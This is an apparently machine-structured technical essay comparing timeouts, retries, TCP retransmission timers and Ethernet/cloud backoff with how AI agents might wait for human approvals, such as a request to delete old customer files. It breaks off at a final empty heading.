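# Timeouts, retries and hedged requests as precedents for AI agents waiting on people

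## What a requester knows while it waits for a reply

Timeouts, retries and hedged requests are ways for a program to handle late replies. With a timeout, it stops waiting after a set time; with a retry, it sends the request again; and with a hedged request, it sends a second copy to another computer and uses whichever reply comes first. Engineers developed these methods for distributed systems, in which many computers do one job by exchanging messages over a network. AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task with tools such as a browser or a command line. They now wait on people in a similar way when they stop to ask a question or get an approval, and some agent products of 2026 put a timer on the wait.

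A requester that is still waiting for a reply can't tell from the silence what happened to its request. Suppose a web shop's program asks a database to record an order and has received no reply after 200 milliseconds. The order may have been lost on the network, it may be in a queue, or the database may be writing it now. The database may also have recorded or rejected the order and sent a reply that was lost. An AI agent is in much the same position if it asks the person it works for whether it may delete a folder of old customer files and has no answer after 20 minutes. The notification may never have reached the person's phone, or it may be under thirty others. The person may be looking through the folder now, or may have decided against the deletion and not replied.

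The difficulty hardly arises inside a single computer, because the operating system can detect which part has failed. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) argued that this is a basic difference between local and distributed programs. In a distributed system, one part can fail while the others carry on, no central component can find out which part failed, and a broken network link looks exactly like a broken processor at the other end. The machine at the other end may also be working but slow. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, trace a family of impossibility results to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from one that is only "very slow". The textbook chapter *The Trouble with Distributed Systems* points out that a process can even pause for so long that other machines declare it dead, and then resume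 without any sign that it had stopped.

### How long replies take

Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving its reply. Most replies come quickly, but a small share, called the long tail, take many times longer than the typical one. An average describes this pattern badly, so engineers describe latency by percentiles. The 95th-percentile latency is the time within which 95% of replies arrive, and the 50th percentile is the median.

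In *A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls*, Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues (2023) studied more than 10,000 kinds of remote procedure call in Google's data centres. A remote procedure call is a request by which one program runs a procedure on another machine. For 90% of the kinds the median latency was 10.7 milliseconds or more, and for half of them the 99th percentile was 225 milliseconds or more. So for half of the kinds, at least one call in a hundred would still be unanswered when the web shop's program reached its 200 milliseconds, even if nothing was wrong. The most heavily used kinds were faster, and the 100 fastest made up 40% of all calls. The researchers also split each call into nine stages, from a queue on the sender's machine, across the network, through the server's queue and the server's own work, and back to another queue on the sender's machine. A finished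 reply can sit in that last queue while the program is still waiting for it. On average the server's work took up nearly all of the time, but among the slowest calls the network and the queues took a considerable share.

The nearest large measurement of how long people take to reply is for email. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) covers 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users. The most common reply time was two minutes, half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% came within a day. The slowest replies raised the mean to 1,157 minutes, or over 19 hours, about 25 times the median. Replies took longer when messages arrived at night or at the weekend.

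The median email reply thus takes about 260,000 times as long as 10.7 milliseconds. Reply times vary widely in both settings. In eight Google services that the researchers examined closely, the 95th percentile was between 1.86 and 10.6 times the median. In email, about a third of replies took longer than 164 minutes, or 3.5 times the median.

Approval requests differ from email, and the email figures probably make people look somewhat more responsive than they are. Kooti and colleagues included only pairs who had replied to each other at least five times in each direction, and messages that never got a reply have no reply time to count. Users replied to about 25% of the messages they received on days with little mail and to less than 5% on days with about 100 messages, though the replies they did send came no later on busy days. Those percentages count advertisements and spam as messages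 received, but the share also fell when the researchers counted only mail from people the user had exchanged messages with.

### How much the silence tells

Silence does carry some information, and more of it as time passes. Let q be the share of requests that never get a reply, for whatever reason, and let S(t) be the share of eventual replies that take longer than t. If nothing has come by time t, the probability that nothing ever will is

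q / (q + (1 − q) · S(t))

Two made-up values of q illustrate this. Suppose that one database call in a thousand never gets a reply. When a call has been out for longer than 99% of replies take, the probability that no reply will come is only about 9%. It reaches 50% when the call has been out for longer than 99.9% of replies take. Suppose instead that a person leaves one request in five unanswered and otherwise replies at the speed of the email users. After 20 minutes, the agent has learned very little. Between half and two thirds of the replies that will come are still outstanding, so the probability of no reply has risen only from 20% to about 30%. After a day, it is above 70%.

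The formula also treats every failure to get a reply the same way, whether the message was lost, the server crashed, the person ignored the request, or the person meant no. The longer the requester waits, the more likely it is that one of these has happened, but the requester can't tell which from the elapsed time alone.

### What a timeout can trigger

A timeout is a preset time after which the requester does something besides wait. One reason to set one is that a waiting program ties up memory and network connections, and if enough requests hang, the machine can run out of them. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library on the company's engineering practice, gives a rule for choosing the length. The engineer picks an acceptable rate of false timeouts, in which the timer runs out on a reply that was on its way, and sets the timeout to the matching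 percentile of the recipient's past response times. An acceptable rate of 0.1% gives the 99.9th percentile. By the same reasoning, a one-day timer on email would still cut off up to a tenth of the replies that were coming.

A timeout can be false because the timer covers more than the request. In one Amazon system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, a few calls timed out whenever engineers had just put new servers into service. The timer also covered setting up a secure connection, which alone took longer than 20 milliseconds. The engineers first lengthened the timeout for that case and later had each server open its connections before any traffic arrived.

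Designing a timeout means choosing how long the system waits and what it does when the time is up, which is called the timeout action. There are six timeout actions.

| Timeout action | The order sent to the database | The request to delete the files |
|---|---|---|
| Resend | Send the order to the same database again | Remind the same person |
| Ask elsewhere | Send it to another copy of the database | Ask a colleague |
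| Stop asking | Send this database no requests for a while | Send this person no requests for a while |
| Hold | Keep the order pending until a reply comes | Leave the files alone and go on waiting |
| Cancel | Give up the order and report an error | Drop the deletion |
| Proceed without a reply | Treat the order as recorded and ship the goods | Delete the files |

A system can use several of these responses in sequence, for example by reminding the person twice, then asking a colleague, then cancelling the deletion. Resending the request, asking someone else and ceasing to ask change only who gets the request and how often, so the files stay in place. Holding or cancelling the deletion affects the action itself, but also leaves the files in place. Only an agent that proceeds without a reply deletes the files, which is what it had asked permission to do.

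The choice of action can matter more than the setting of the timer. An old example is NFS, a system that lets workstations use files stored on a shared server. If the server did not respond, a file operation on a "soft mount" failed after a while and the program received an error, which amounts to cancelling. With a "hard mount", the program hung until the server came back, which amounts to holding. According to Waldo and colleagues, programs that did not handle soft-mount errors could easily corrupt their files. Administrators tried to fix this by adjusting the timeout and the number of retries, but failed. By 1994 hard mounts were almost universal, although they meant that one crashed server could freeze many workstations, including some that seemed unrelated to it.

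### When a request goes out twice

A retry is the same request sent again, which amounts to a reminder when the recipient is a person. Retries are attractive because many faults in distributed systems pass quickly, so a second attempt often succeeds. But the first attempt may have taken effect even though it timed out. For example, if a database recorded an order and only the confirmation was lost, a retry may create a second order.

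Whether that matters depends on whether the request is idempotent, meaning that making it several times has the same effect as making it once. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, gives some simple examples. Reading a page is idempotent. So is deleting a given record, even though a second attempt may return an error because the record no longer exists. Adding a row to a table is not, since three identical requests add three rows. If it is unclear whether an idempotent request arrived, the program can send it again, and in MDN's words "no harm is done".

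Waldo and colleagues give an invented but realistic example of requests that time out even though they reached the recipient. A programmer's application puts jobs into a queue for another component to carry out, and it keeps crashing on timeouts. He changes it to retry until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs now run two, three or four times because the earlier attempts had also reached the queue. The queue can't remove the duplicates because it can't distinguish a repeated job from a new one that looks the same. Giving each request an identifier lets the recipient recognise a repeat. Amazon's call for starting new virtual machines accepts a token for this purpose.

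Idempotence isn't enough to make a retry safe if others are at work in the meantime. In another example from the same paper, a program asks a directory to remove a name, a request that would be harmless to repeat if nothing else changed. The directory removes the name, but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. A second program then adds the same name again for its own purposes, and the first program retries and removes the new entry.

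### Five assumptions about the recipient

Computing's techniques for handling late replies depend on assumptions about the recipient. Five of these assumptions matter most when the recipient is a person instead of a server.

1. **Silence usually means loss or a fault.** A program that resends treats the missing reply as a sign that its request did not get through or that something broke. In the formula above, "usually" requires at least that q be larger than (1 − q) · S(t), so that by the time the timer runs out a reply that never comes is more likely than one that is merely late. It also requires that most of the replies that never come are missing because of a loss or a fault, and not because the recipient chose to say nothing.

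2. **A repeat does no harm.** This covers the result, which should be the same after two requests as after one, and also the recipient, to whom the extra copy should cost little.

3. **Any recipient's answer is as good as another's.** If several servers hold the same data, it makes no difference which of them replies, and the requester can take the first answer that comes.

4. **Delays at different recipients are largely independent.** Suppose that each of two servers is slow once in a hundred requests. If they are slow for unrelated reasons, both are slow at once only one time in 10,000, and asking the second server nearly always helps. If a common cause slows them both, the figure stays at one in a hundred and the second request gains nothing.

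5. **Overload shows itself as errors or queues.** To ease off at the right moment, a requester needs some sign that the recipient has too much to do. A circuit breaker, a component that stops sending requests to a failing recipient, commonly takes its sign from the error rate: as the Amazon Builders' Library describes it, calls stop once errors pass a set threshold. The time that requests spend in a server's queue can serve the same purpose.

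## TCP's retransmission timer: learning how long to wait

The Transmission Control Protocol, or TCP, is a set of rules that computers use to send data reliably over the Internet, which sometimes loses data. The sender splits the data into packets, and the receiver returns short messages, called acknowledgements, to confirm which packets have arrived. The sender's retransmission timer sets how long it waits for an acknowledgement before sending a packet again. The time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement is called the round-trip time, or latency.

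No fixed length suits this timer, because the other computer may be in the next room or on another continent, and the round trip can lengthen greatly while data is flowing. With a short timeout, the sender detects lost packets quickly but also resends packets that were only late. Karn and Partridge, in *Improving Round-Trip Time Estimates in Reliable Transport Protocols*, note that a sender that waits exactly the median round-trip time would resend about half of its packets unnecessarily. TCP senders therefore measure recent round trips and adjust the timeout to them.

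### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986 the Internet had the first of several congestion collapses. Data throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, describes how he and Mike Karels investigated and found that the TCP software in Berkeley's version of Unix behaved badly under load.

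One fault was in the timer. TCP's specification suggested that senders keep a running average of the round-trip time and wait twice that long before resending a packet. That is long enough on a quiet network, but on a busy one packets have to queue. Queueing theory predicts that the round-trip time and its variation both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load as a share of capacity. At 75% of capacity, the load on the Arpanet (an early part of the Internet) in a later collapse, round-trip times should vary by a factor of sixteen. Jacobson calculated that a timeout of twice the average could cope with loads of at most 30%. Above that, senders resent packets that were still in a queue. The copies took up capacity that was already short, so the queues grew and more timers ran out.

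The repair consisted of seven changes to the software. One made the timeout depend on how much round-trip times varied, and another doubled it after each failed attempt. A third treated a timeout as a sign of congestion and halved the amount of data the sender kept in transit. On most network paths, fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage, so a missing packet had probably been dropped because a queue was full. Jacobson tested this change with four pairs of computers sharing one link. Without it, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, and with it only 89 of 8,281 were. Jacobson added that a sender can safely infer from a timeout that a packet was lost only if the timers are in good shape.

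### How the sender computes the timeout

The current rules are in Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, a standard that engineers usually call RFC 6298. Until it has measured anything, the sender uses a timeout of one second. After that it keeps two numbers for each connection. SRTT, the smoothed round-trip time, is a running average, and RTTVAR, the round-trip time variation, is a running estimate of how far the measurements stray from that average. When the first measurement R arrives, the sender sets

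SRTT = R

RTTVAR = R / 2

timeout = SRTT + 4 · RTTVAR

The first computed timeout is therefore three times the first round trip. For every later measurement R′, the sender updates the numbers in this order:

RTTVAR = 3/4 · RTTVAR + 1/4 · |SRTT − R′|

SRTT = 7/8 · SRTT + 1/8 · R′

timeout = SRTT + 4 · RTTVAR

The old average serves as a prediction of the next round trip, and |SRTT − R′| is the size of the error. Each new measurement moves the average an eighth of the way towards itself, so the influence of any one measurement falls by about half over the next five. The variation moves faster, going a quarter of the way towards each new error. Jacobson chose this larger weight so that the timeout would rise quickly when the network slowed down. The timeout falls more slowly, because a sudden improvement is also a prediction error and at first adds to the variation. He used the average size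 of the error instead of the statistical variance because calculating it requires no squares or square roots. The fractions also suited the computers of the day, which could divide by four or eight by shifting bits.

Jacobson's 1988 paper multiplied the variation by two, and a revised version raised the multiplier to four. Allman and Paxson, in *On Estimating End-to-End Network Path Properties*, later tested different multipliers on recordings of 14,433 real connections from 1995. They computed when each version of the timer would have run out and whether an acknowledgement was on its way at that point. With a multiplier of two, an average of 13.6% of a connection's timeouts were false. A multiplier of four reduced this to 4.7% and eight to 1.5%, but each increase made the sender wait longer before resending lost packets.

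RFC 6298 also says that the sender should raise any computed timeout below one second to one second, even when a round trip takes only 50 milliseconds. Paxson and colleagues justify this minimum as a cautious measure against needless retransmission, and the evidence from the recordings supports that reasoning. The minimum cut the average share of false timeouts from 4.7% to 0.6%, but increased the total time spent waiting to replace lost packets by 57%. A fixed timeout of one second involved about as much waiting but produced ten times as many false timeouts as the adaptive timer with the minimum.

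The fractions 1/8 and 1/4 mattered much less than the floor, the minimum timeout. Even with no floor, a timer that used only the first measurement of each connection did tolerably well, with 2.9% false timeouts. Allman and Paxson found no "sweet spot" that gave both the quickest recovery and the fewest false timeouts, and concluded that the tradeoff between the two is probably fundamental. Where to set the floor is also a matter of judgment. Gurtov and Ludwig (2003), in *Responding to Spurious Timeouts in TCP*, already noted a trend towards minimum timeouts below one second.

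### Replies that the sender must not measure

A retransmission makes the next round-trip measurement ambiguous. Suppose the sender transmits a packet, sends it again after one second, and receives an acknowledgement a tenth of a second later. The round trip took 1.1 seconds if the acknowledgement is for the first copy and 0.1 seconds if it is for the second, and the sender has no way to tell which.

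When a packet had been sent more than once, TCP software of the 1980s mostly guessed which copy an acknowledgement was for, and Karn and Partridge show that both guesses distort the round-trip estimate. Some programs timed from the first copy. If that copy was lost, the measurement included the whole timeout, which raised the average and the next timeout. On a connection with many losses, the estimate could grow without limit. Other programs timed from the latest copy. If the timeout was slightly too short, the acknowledgement of the original tended to arrive just after the second copy had gone out. The program then recorded a near-zero round trip and shortened the timeout further. The estimate settled far too low, and the sender kept duplicating its packets.

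Karn's rule is to discard the measurement whenever the packet has been sent more than once, and RFC 6298 requires this unless the sender can tell the copies apart. If the sender did only this, and a slower route made every round trip longer than the timeout, it would retransmit every packet, discard every measurement and never correct the timeout. The rule therefore also requires the sender to keep the doubled timeout for the next packet, and to return to the computed one only after an acknowledgement of a packet that it sent once. The longer wait gives the sender a chance to measure the new delay. Karn and Partridge report that this worked on amateur packet radio, where the estimates stayed steady although the network often lost more than half of the packets.

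### Detecting a needless retransmission

TCP engineers call a false timeout "spurious". Sarolahti, Kojo and colleagues (2009), in *Forward RTO-Recovery (F-RTO)*, list causes such as a phone switching to another radio mast or other traffic arriving on a slow link. Their method detects many of these timeouts from the acknowledgements alone, using the fact that a TCP acknowledgement covers all the data up to some point.

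Suppose packets 1 to 10 are outstanding when the timer runs out. An ordinary sender retransmits packet 1, then packet 2 and the rest. A sender using F-RTO also retransmits packet 1, but when an acknowledgement arrives that covers packet 1 but not everything outstanding, it sends two new packets, 11 and 12, and looks at the next acknowledgement. If that one covers further packets that the sender did not retransmit, the originals must have arrived, and the sender stops retransmitting. If it only repeats the previous acknowledgement, a packet is probably missing, and the sender goes back to the ordinary procedure. Because F-RTO avoids most duplicates, the sender can also time the late acknowledgements that Karn's rule would have made it discard, and its timeout becomes longer and more accurate.

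Another solution is to label the copies. *The Eifel Detection Algorithm for TCP* (2003), from the IETF, which publishes the Internet's technical standards, describes a method that uses timestamps to show which copy the receiver answered. *A Formal Analysis of Karn's Algorithm*, by von Hippel, McMillan and colleagues, explains that QUIC, a newer protocol, avoids the ambiguity by giving every transmission its own number.

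### The same formula applied to a person

An agent could use Jacobson's formula to decide when to remind someone. Suppose a person answers an agent's first five requests after 4, 6, 5, 180 and 5 minutes, the long delay being due to a meeting. For now, the agent only records the times and sends no reminders. Without the one-second floor and the precision of the clock, the formula gives the following values.

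| Reply time (minutes) | Smoothed time | Variation | Timeout for the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| 180 | 26.3 | 45.2 | 207.0 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 39.2 | 180.5 |

The timeout is sensible up to the third reply. Then a meeting delays one reply, and the timeout rises to almost three and a half hours, mostly because of the variation, which the formula multiplies by four. If the notification of the next request gets lost, the agent will wait that long before sending another. The timeout also falls slowly. If every later reply came after five minutes, the timeout would need ten replies to drop below one hour and 25 to drop back below 12 minutes. A TCP connection can collect that many measurements in seconds, but an agent that asks one person a few questions a day would need a week or more.

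In practice the agent would not have recorded the 180 minutes, because its timer would have run out first. The timeout was 11.1 minutes when it sent the fourth request. TCP's rules double the wait after each attempt, so the agent would have sent reminders after about 11, 33, 78 and 166 minutes. The person comes out of the meeting after 180 minutes, finds five copies of the question and answers it. Under Karn's rule the agent discards this measurement, because it can't know which copy prompted the answer. It keeps the doubled timeout of about 178 minutes for the fifth request, which the person answers in five minutes. That measurement is valid, so the agent uses it to update the old average, and the new timeout is 10.1 minutes. This is a minute shorter than before the three-hour absence, so the agent will send four reminders again during the next three-hour meeting.

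The second half of Karn's rule doesn't help here because it was designed for lasting delays. If the person had moved to a job where every answer took three hours, the fifth request would have produced a valid long measurement. But an absence is over by the time the next request goes out. Most delays on the Internet are also brief. In Allman and Paxson's recordings, 62% of the false timeouts were followed by a round trip shorter than the timeout, and only just over 2% by a run of ten or more slow ones.

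Even an estimator that records every spike can still set too short a timeout for the next one if spikes are rare. Von Hippel and colleagues constructed a series in which 99 round trips out of 100 take 60 milliseconds and the hundredth takes 75, and they left out the one-second minimum timeout. Between spikes, the estimated variation shrinks so far that the timeout falls below 75 milliseconds, so the timer runs out at every spike. The Internet tolerates such errors because they mostly slow down the connection concerned and happen when the network has room for the extra packets. If the recipient is a person, the extra copies take up some of that person's attention.

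### What can be saved

The trouble with the formula is that it uses the mean, which is much more sensitive to a single extreme value than a percentile is. The median of the five reply times is five minutes, and it would still be five if the person had been away for a week. Amazon's percentile rule also makes explicit how often the agent will send an unneeded reminder, which Jacobson's multiplier of four leaves implicit.

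This works only if the data include late replies. The agent should time every answer from the first request, whether or not it sent reminders. Karn and Partridge rejected this method for TCP because a lost first copy inflates the measurement and so the average. In a percentile, an inflated value is just one more late reply, and the agent mainly needs to know how long it takes to get an answer after asking. It could also label each copy, as QUIC does, for example by giving every notification its own reply button, but that shows only which button the person pressed. Someone may have read the first message, thought about it for an hour and then answered through the second because it was at the top of the screen. The agent should also record a request still unanswered after 40 minutes as a reply time longer than 40 minutes.

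Percentiles take more replies to estimate, at least dozens for a useful result. With only five, the best guess at the 95th percentile is the longest reply time, so the agent would again wait three hours. If a person never answers one request in five, no timeout covers 95% of the requests, however many the agent has seen.

Separate estimates for different times of day help with absences that follow a pattern. Kooti and colleagues found that people reply to email more slowly at night and at weekends, so a request sent at ten on a Tuesday morning should not share an average with one sent at seven on a Friday evening. The agent can count only working hours as waiting time, or keep one record for working hours and another for the rest, though each record then fills more slowly. The person's calendar would work better for the meeting, because it shows the absence before the agent asks anything.

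F-RTO also has a rough counterpart. If the agent has three questions open and gets an answer to one it did not repeat, it knows its messages are reaching the person. The inference is weaker than in TCP, where the receiver acknowledges data in order, because people answer the easy question first and may have left the other two for later on purpose.

### Language models that estimate the wait

All of these methods treat requests much the same, though reviewing a contract takes longer than confirming a meeting time. A language model can read the request and take its content into account. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can do this for technical processes. The paper argues against statistical estimators because they average over unlike cases, such as downloading a small software package and a huge one with the same command.

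In their experiment an agent had just given a command to a simulated Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run programs under central control. It could pause for any number of seconds and then check, and the check returned only "pending" or "done". There were three commands: updating a program, restarting a service and enlarging a cluster, with mean durations of 35, 45 and 55 seconds. Before each attempt the agent saw which commands it had given earlier, how long it had waited and how many checks it had needed. The researchers ran four models for 12 attempts and scored each attempt as

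number of checks × exp(delay after completion / true duration)

where a lower score is better. One check at exactly the right moment scores 1. A second check doubles the score, as much as waiting about 69% too long would, so it paid the agents to err on the late side.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them from attempt to attempt. GPT-5.1 chose roughly the right durations from the start, apparently because it could judge them from the commands. Qwen3-next, a smaller model, paused for 60 seconds every time and still scored well, which makes the task a weak test of learning. She and her colleagues explain that 60 seconds happened to cover the longest delays. They put those delays at about 55 seconds, but they also give 55 seconds as the mean for the slowest command.

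The prompt weakens it further, since it told the models to start with a long wait and then cut it by 10 to 20% at a time. The falling curves of Gemini and Claude may show little more than that they followed this instruction, and She and colleagues acknowledge the built-in strategy as a limitation. In a longer run, another model, Kimi K2, cut its wait for restarting the service step by step from 90 seconds to 45. It then took the falling numbers as a sign that the system had become faster, and chose 40. But those numbers were its own waits, and nothing in the design made the restarts quicker. Like a TCP sender that times from the wrong copy, the model mistook an effect of its own behaviour for a measurement. The experiment also included no statistical estimator for comparison, so the claim that language models do better remains untested.

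She and colleagues drew the delays from Gamma distributions, which describe the total time of a job with several independent stages, and kept them within fixed limits. With the parameter they chose, the 95th percentile is only about 1.4 times the median. That is a shorter tail than in any of the eight Google services that Seemakhupt and colleagues examined closely, and far shorter than in email. Every simulated command eventually finished, and checking on it early did not disturb it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that a model can guess sensible waits for machine processes it has never timed, but it is not evidence that a model can do the same for people, who may be in meetings or unwilling to answer.

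### Silence is never an acknowledgement

Of the six timeout actions, TCP's timer triggers resending. A better estimate of how long to wait, from whatever source, only helps the sender choose when to resend. When the timer runs out, the sender retransmits the oldest unacknowledged packet, doubles the timeout and restarts the timer. It turns the timer off only when the receiver has acknowledged everything outstanding. However long it waits, it never counts a packet as delivered because nobody has objected.

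A TCP acknowledgement also means less than an approval. The receiving computer's software sends it automatically, usually within a fraction of a second, and it confirms only that the data arrived. The closest equivalent for an agent is a signal from the person's phone that it has displayed the notification. TCP's methods suit that signal well because phones respond quickly and constantly, so the agent can collect plenty of measurements, and a missing signal suggests a loss or a fault. Once the phone has confirmed delivery, there is no loss for a second copy to repair, and the agent is waiting only for the person to decide. If the owner of the old customer files has not answered after 207 minutes, an agent that followed TCP's rules would ask again and leave the files where they are.

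## Exponential backoff in Ethernet and cloud services

In exponential backoff, a sender multiplies its wait by a constant factor, usually two, after each failed attempt. TCP's sender does this with its timeout. Ethernet, a system for connecting the computers in a building, uses the same doubling to let many computers share one cable. In *Ethernet*, Metcalfe and Boggs (1976) describe an early version at Xerox with 100 computers, or stations, along a kilometre of cable. Only one station could send at a time, and no central controller decided whose turn it was.

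If two stations on an Ethernet cable sent at once, their packets collided and no receiver could read either one. Each station therefore waited for any current transmission to end before sending. But stations that became ready during a long packet all started as soon as it ended, and their packets collided. Each station detected the collision within microseconds by comparing the bits on the cable with those it was sending, and stopped. If they had all retried immediately, or after the same fixed wait, they would have collided again.

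### Ethernet's rule

Each station instead draws its wait at random, in units called slots. A slot is the longest time that a station can need to detect a collision, so if two stations start one slot apart, the later one hears the earlier one and holds back. In the 1976 version, the average wait doubled after each collision. The later standard, IEEE 802.3, fixed the details. After a packet's nth collision, the station waits a random whole number of slots from

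0 to 2^min(n, 10) − 1

Ethernet's range of possible random delays stops growing after the tenth collision, when it has 1,024 values. After 16 failed attempts, the station gives up and reports an error.

Suppose that two stations have just collided and no others want to send. They collide again only if they draw the same number.

| Collisions so far | Possible waits (slots) | Chance that both draw the same | Chance of having collided every time up to and including this draw |
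|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

In an unlucky case, both stations draw 0 the first time and 2 the second, and collide twice more. If they then draw 1 and 5, the first station sends after one slot and the second waits until the cable is free. The delay is small compared with the time it takes to send a packet. Metcalfe and Boggs used a slot of 16 microseconds in their calculations, so seven slots take 112 microseconds, while a packet of 4,096 bits took about 1,370 microseconds to send.

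The range has to grow because a station can't tell how many others it is competing with. In Metcalfe and Boggs' model, Q stations are waiting and each sends in a given slot with probability 1/Q, which is the best choice. The probability that exactly one of them sends is then

(1 − 1/Q)^(Q − 1)

or about 37% when Q is large. If 100 stations each sent with probability 1/2, the chance of a slot with exactly one sender would be practically zero. Doubling spreads the attempts out until the range roughly suits the number of competitors, while two stations on a quiet network rarely need more than a few short waits.

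An Ethernet station also has better information than a TCP sender, which has to infer congestion from a missing acknowledgement. The station detects the collision directly, so it lengthens its wait only when another station has transmitted at the same time.

### When doubling is not enough

Aldous (1987), in *Ultimate instability of exponential back-off protocol for acknowledgment-based transmission control*, proved that under exponential backoff in an idealised network, the rate of successful transmissions eventually falls to zero, however rarely new messages arrive. The model divides time into slots, has infinitely many users and never drops a message.

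The cause is that the messages don't back off enough. New messages keep arriving and trying to send without having collided before, while older ones accumulate and still try occasionally. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026), in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols*, explain that the expected number of attempts per slot can keep growing with the logarithm of the elapsed time. When that number is high, a slot almost never has exactly one attempt, which is what a message needs to get through. Goldberg and Lapinskas also proved Aldous's conjecture that no other choice of waits fixes this if a message's chance of sending depends only on how often it has collided.

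This result doesn't apply to Ethernet, which doesn't meet its assumptions. Ethernet drops a message after 16 collisions, and it has at most 1,024 queues of messages, with only the first message in each queue competing for the cable. The limit on attempts is as much a part of the method as the doubling, because dropping messages after any fixed number of collisions makes every backoff rule stable, although the dropped messages are lost.

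Doubling the wait after each collision is not always the best rule. Goldberg and Lapinskas cite a result by Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff for networks with a large, fixed number of queues. In these networks, doubling becomes unstable when more than one new message arrives every two slots on average. Waits that grow more slowly, as a power of the number of collisions, can handle any load below one message per slot.

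### Jitter in cloud services

Programs that call a cloud service can also end up retrying at the same time. If a hundred of them fail at the same moment and each waits exactly one second, then two, then four, they all retry together each time. Jitter, a random change to each wait, spreads the retries out. Ethernet already picks each wait at random, but a programmer who writes a retry loop can easily double the waits and leave out the randomness.

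In March 2015 Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division (AWS), published *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, which simulates many clients that start at once and try to update the same database row. One client succeeds in each round and the others have to try again. Bellani's *A simple way to deal with the principal threat to scalability* quotes the set-up and applies the method to programs that compete for a lock.

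In a hypothetical case with perfect timing and no jitter, 100 clients each try to make one update, and one succeeds per round. The first round has 100 calls, the second 99 and so on, for a total of 5,050. Doubling the waits spaces the rounds further apart but doesn't reduce the number of calls, because the remaining clients have all failed equally often and so wait equally long. If the waits start at 0.1 seconds and are capped at 10 seconds, the last client finishes after more than 15 minutes. On a real network, delays vary a little, so the clients drift somewhat out of step and the result is less extreme.

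The version called full jitter draws each wait from the whole range:

wait = random number between 0 and min(cap, base × 2^attempt)

The base is the starting value and the cap is the longest wait allowed. With a base of 0.1 seconds, the ranges are 0 to 0.1 seconds, 0 to 0.2, 0 to 0.4 and so on. Ethernet's rule is nearly the same.

Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, a software company's guide, gives formulas for two further versions of jitter. Equal jitter keeps half of the computed wait and randomises the other half. Decorrelated jitter draws a random number between the base and three times the previous wait, up to the cap. The guide also quotes Brooker's verdict that backoff without jitter was "the clear loser", as it needed more calls and took longer. According to Vercel, a cloud hosting company, full jitter sends the server the fewest calls of the three. Equal jitter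 needs slightly more calls than full jitter and takes much longer to finish, while decorrelated jitter finishes fastest but needs the most calls.

Vercel also states that jitter changes the timing of retries but not their number. This claim and Brooker's result, which seems to contradict it, apply to different failures. Spreading clients out prevents failures, and so saves retries, when the clients fail because they interfered with each other. If a server is failing for some other reason, the spread-out retries fail too.

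### What Amazon advises

AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) tells developers to lengthen the intervals between retries exponentially, add jitter and limit the number of retries. Capping the interval doesn't remove the need for that limit because, as the Amazon Builders' Library points out, once all the clients reach the maximum interval, they keep retrying at that rate.

The same article advises developers to retry at only one point in a chain of services. If a customer's request passes through five layers and each layer tries three times, a failing database gets 3^5 = 243 times its normal load. The article also warns against repeating a request the server has rejected as faulty, because the server will usually reject it again. Amazon adds jitter to scheduled jobs as well, because many would otherwise start in the first seconds of a minute or just after midnight.

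Brooker later worried that he had made jitter popular without explaining what backoff can't do. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff helps with short overloads, which last about as long as clients are willing to wait. In a longer overload, it helps only if it reduces the total work. It does this when each client finishes one request before starting the next, because a longer wait then delays the client's later requests and it sends fewer of them. If a million customers each visit a website once a day, making one customer wait doesn't delay the next customer's request. In his simulation of a long overload, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries when there were a very large number of clients, but was very effective with a limited number of clients, each sending one request at a time.

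### One agent, or a hundred

An agent that asks one person one question has no collision to avoid, because a person can read two messages that arrive at the same moment. The agent also doesn't need to wait a random time before retrying, since there is no other sender whose retries could coincide with its own.

Backoff can't settle the competition between the agent's question and other mail for the person's attention. It works on Ethernet because every station follows it. Metcalfe and Boggs noted that a station could take over the cable by not lengthening its waits, and they had the software in each station prevent this. An inbox has no such rule, so if the agent sends fewer messages, mail from colleagues and newsletters keeps arriving at the same rate.

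A hundred agents asking the same person questions would overload that person. If each has one question at nine in the morning and each answer takes two minutes, the person has 200 minutes of work. Jitter could spread the questions over an eight-hour day, but they would still take 200 minutes to answer and would interrupt the person about every five minutes. A burst at nine might be easier to handle, since the person could go through the questions in one sitting. Longer waits would reduce the number of questions only if each agent stopped working until it had its answer, because an agent that turns to another task will soon have another question.

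Merging questions reduces the person's work. If forty of the hundred agents want to know whether they may delete customer files that are more than seven years old, one question can replace forty and save 78 minutes. The other sixty questions still need separate decisions, but putting them in one list can spare the person most of the interruptions.

Ethernet's stations could communicate only over the cable, and Metcalfe and Boggs left out a central controller because it could fail or become a bottleneck. Agents that work for one company can instead put their questions in a shared list to be merged into one. The first question then has to wait while others collect, and a single yes may cover cases that differ. If the merged question covers forty folders, one might contain evidence for a lawsuit, so the question should name the folders and let the person exclude some of them.

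Amazon's warning about retries at several layers also applies to agents. If a helper agent asks the main agent a question three times, the main agent sends the person three messages for each request, and the phone shows each message three times, the person gets 27 notifications about one question. Only one of these three layers should send reminders.

### A lost packet and an unread message

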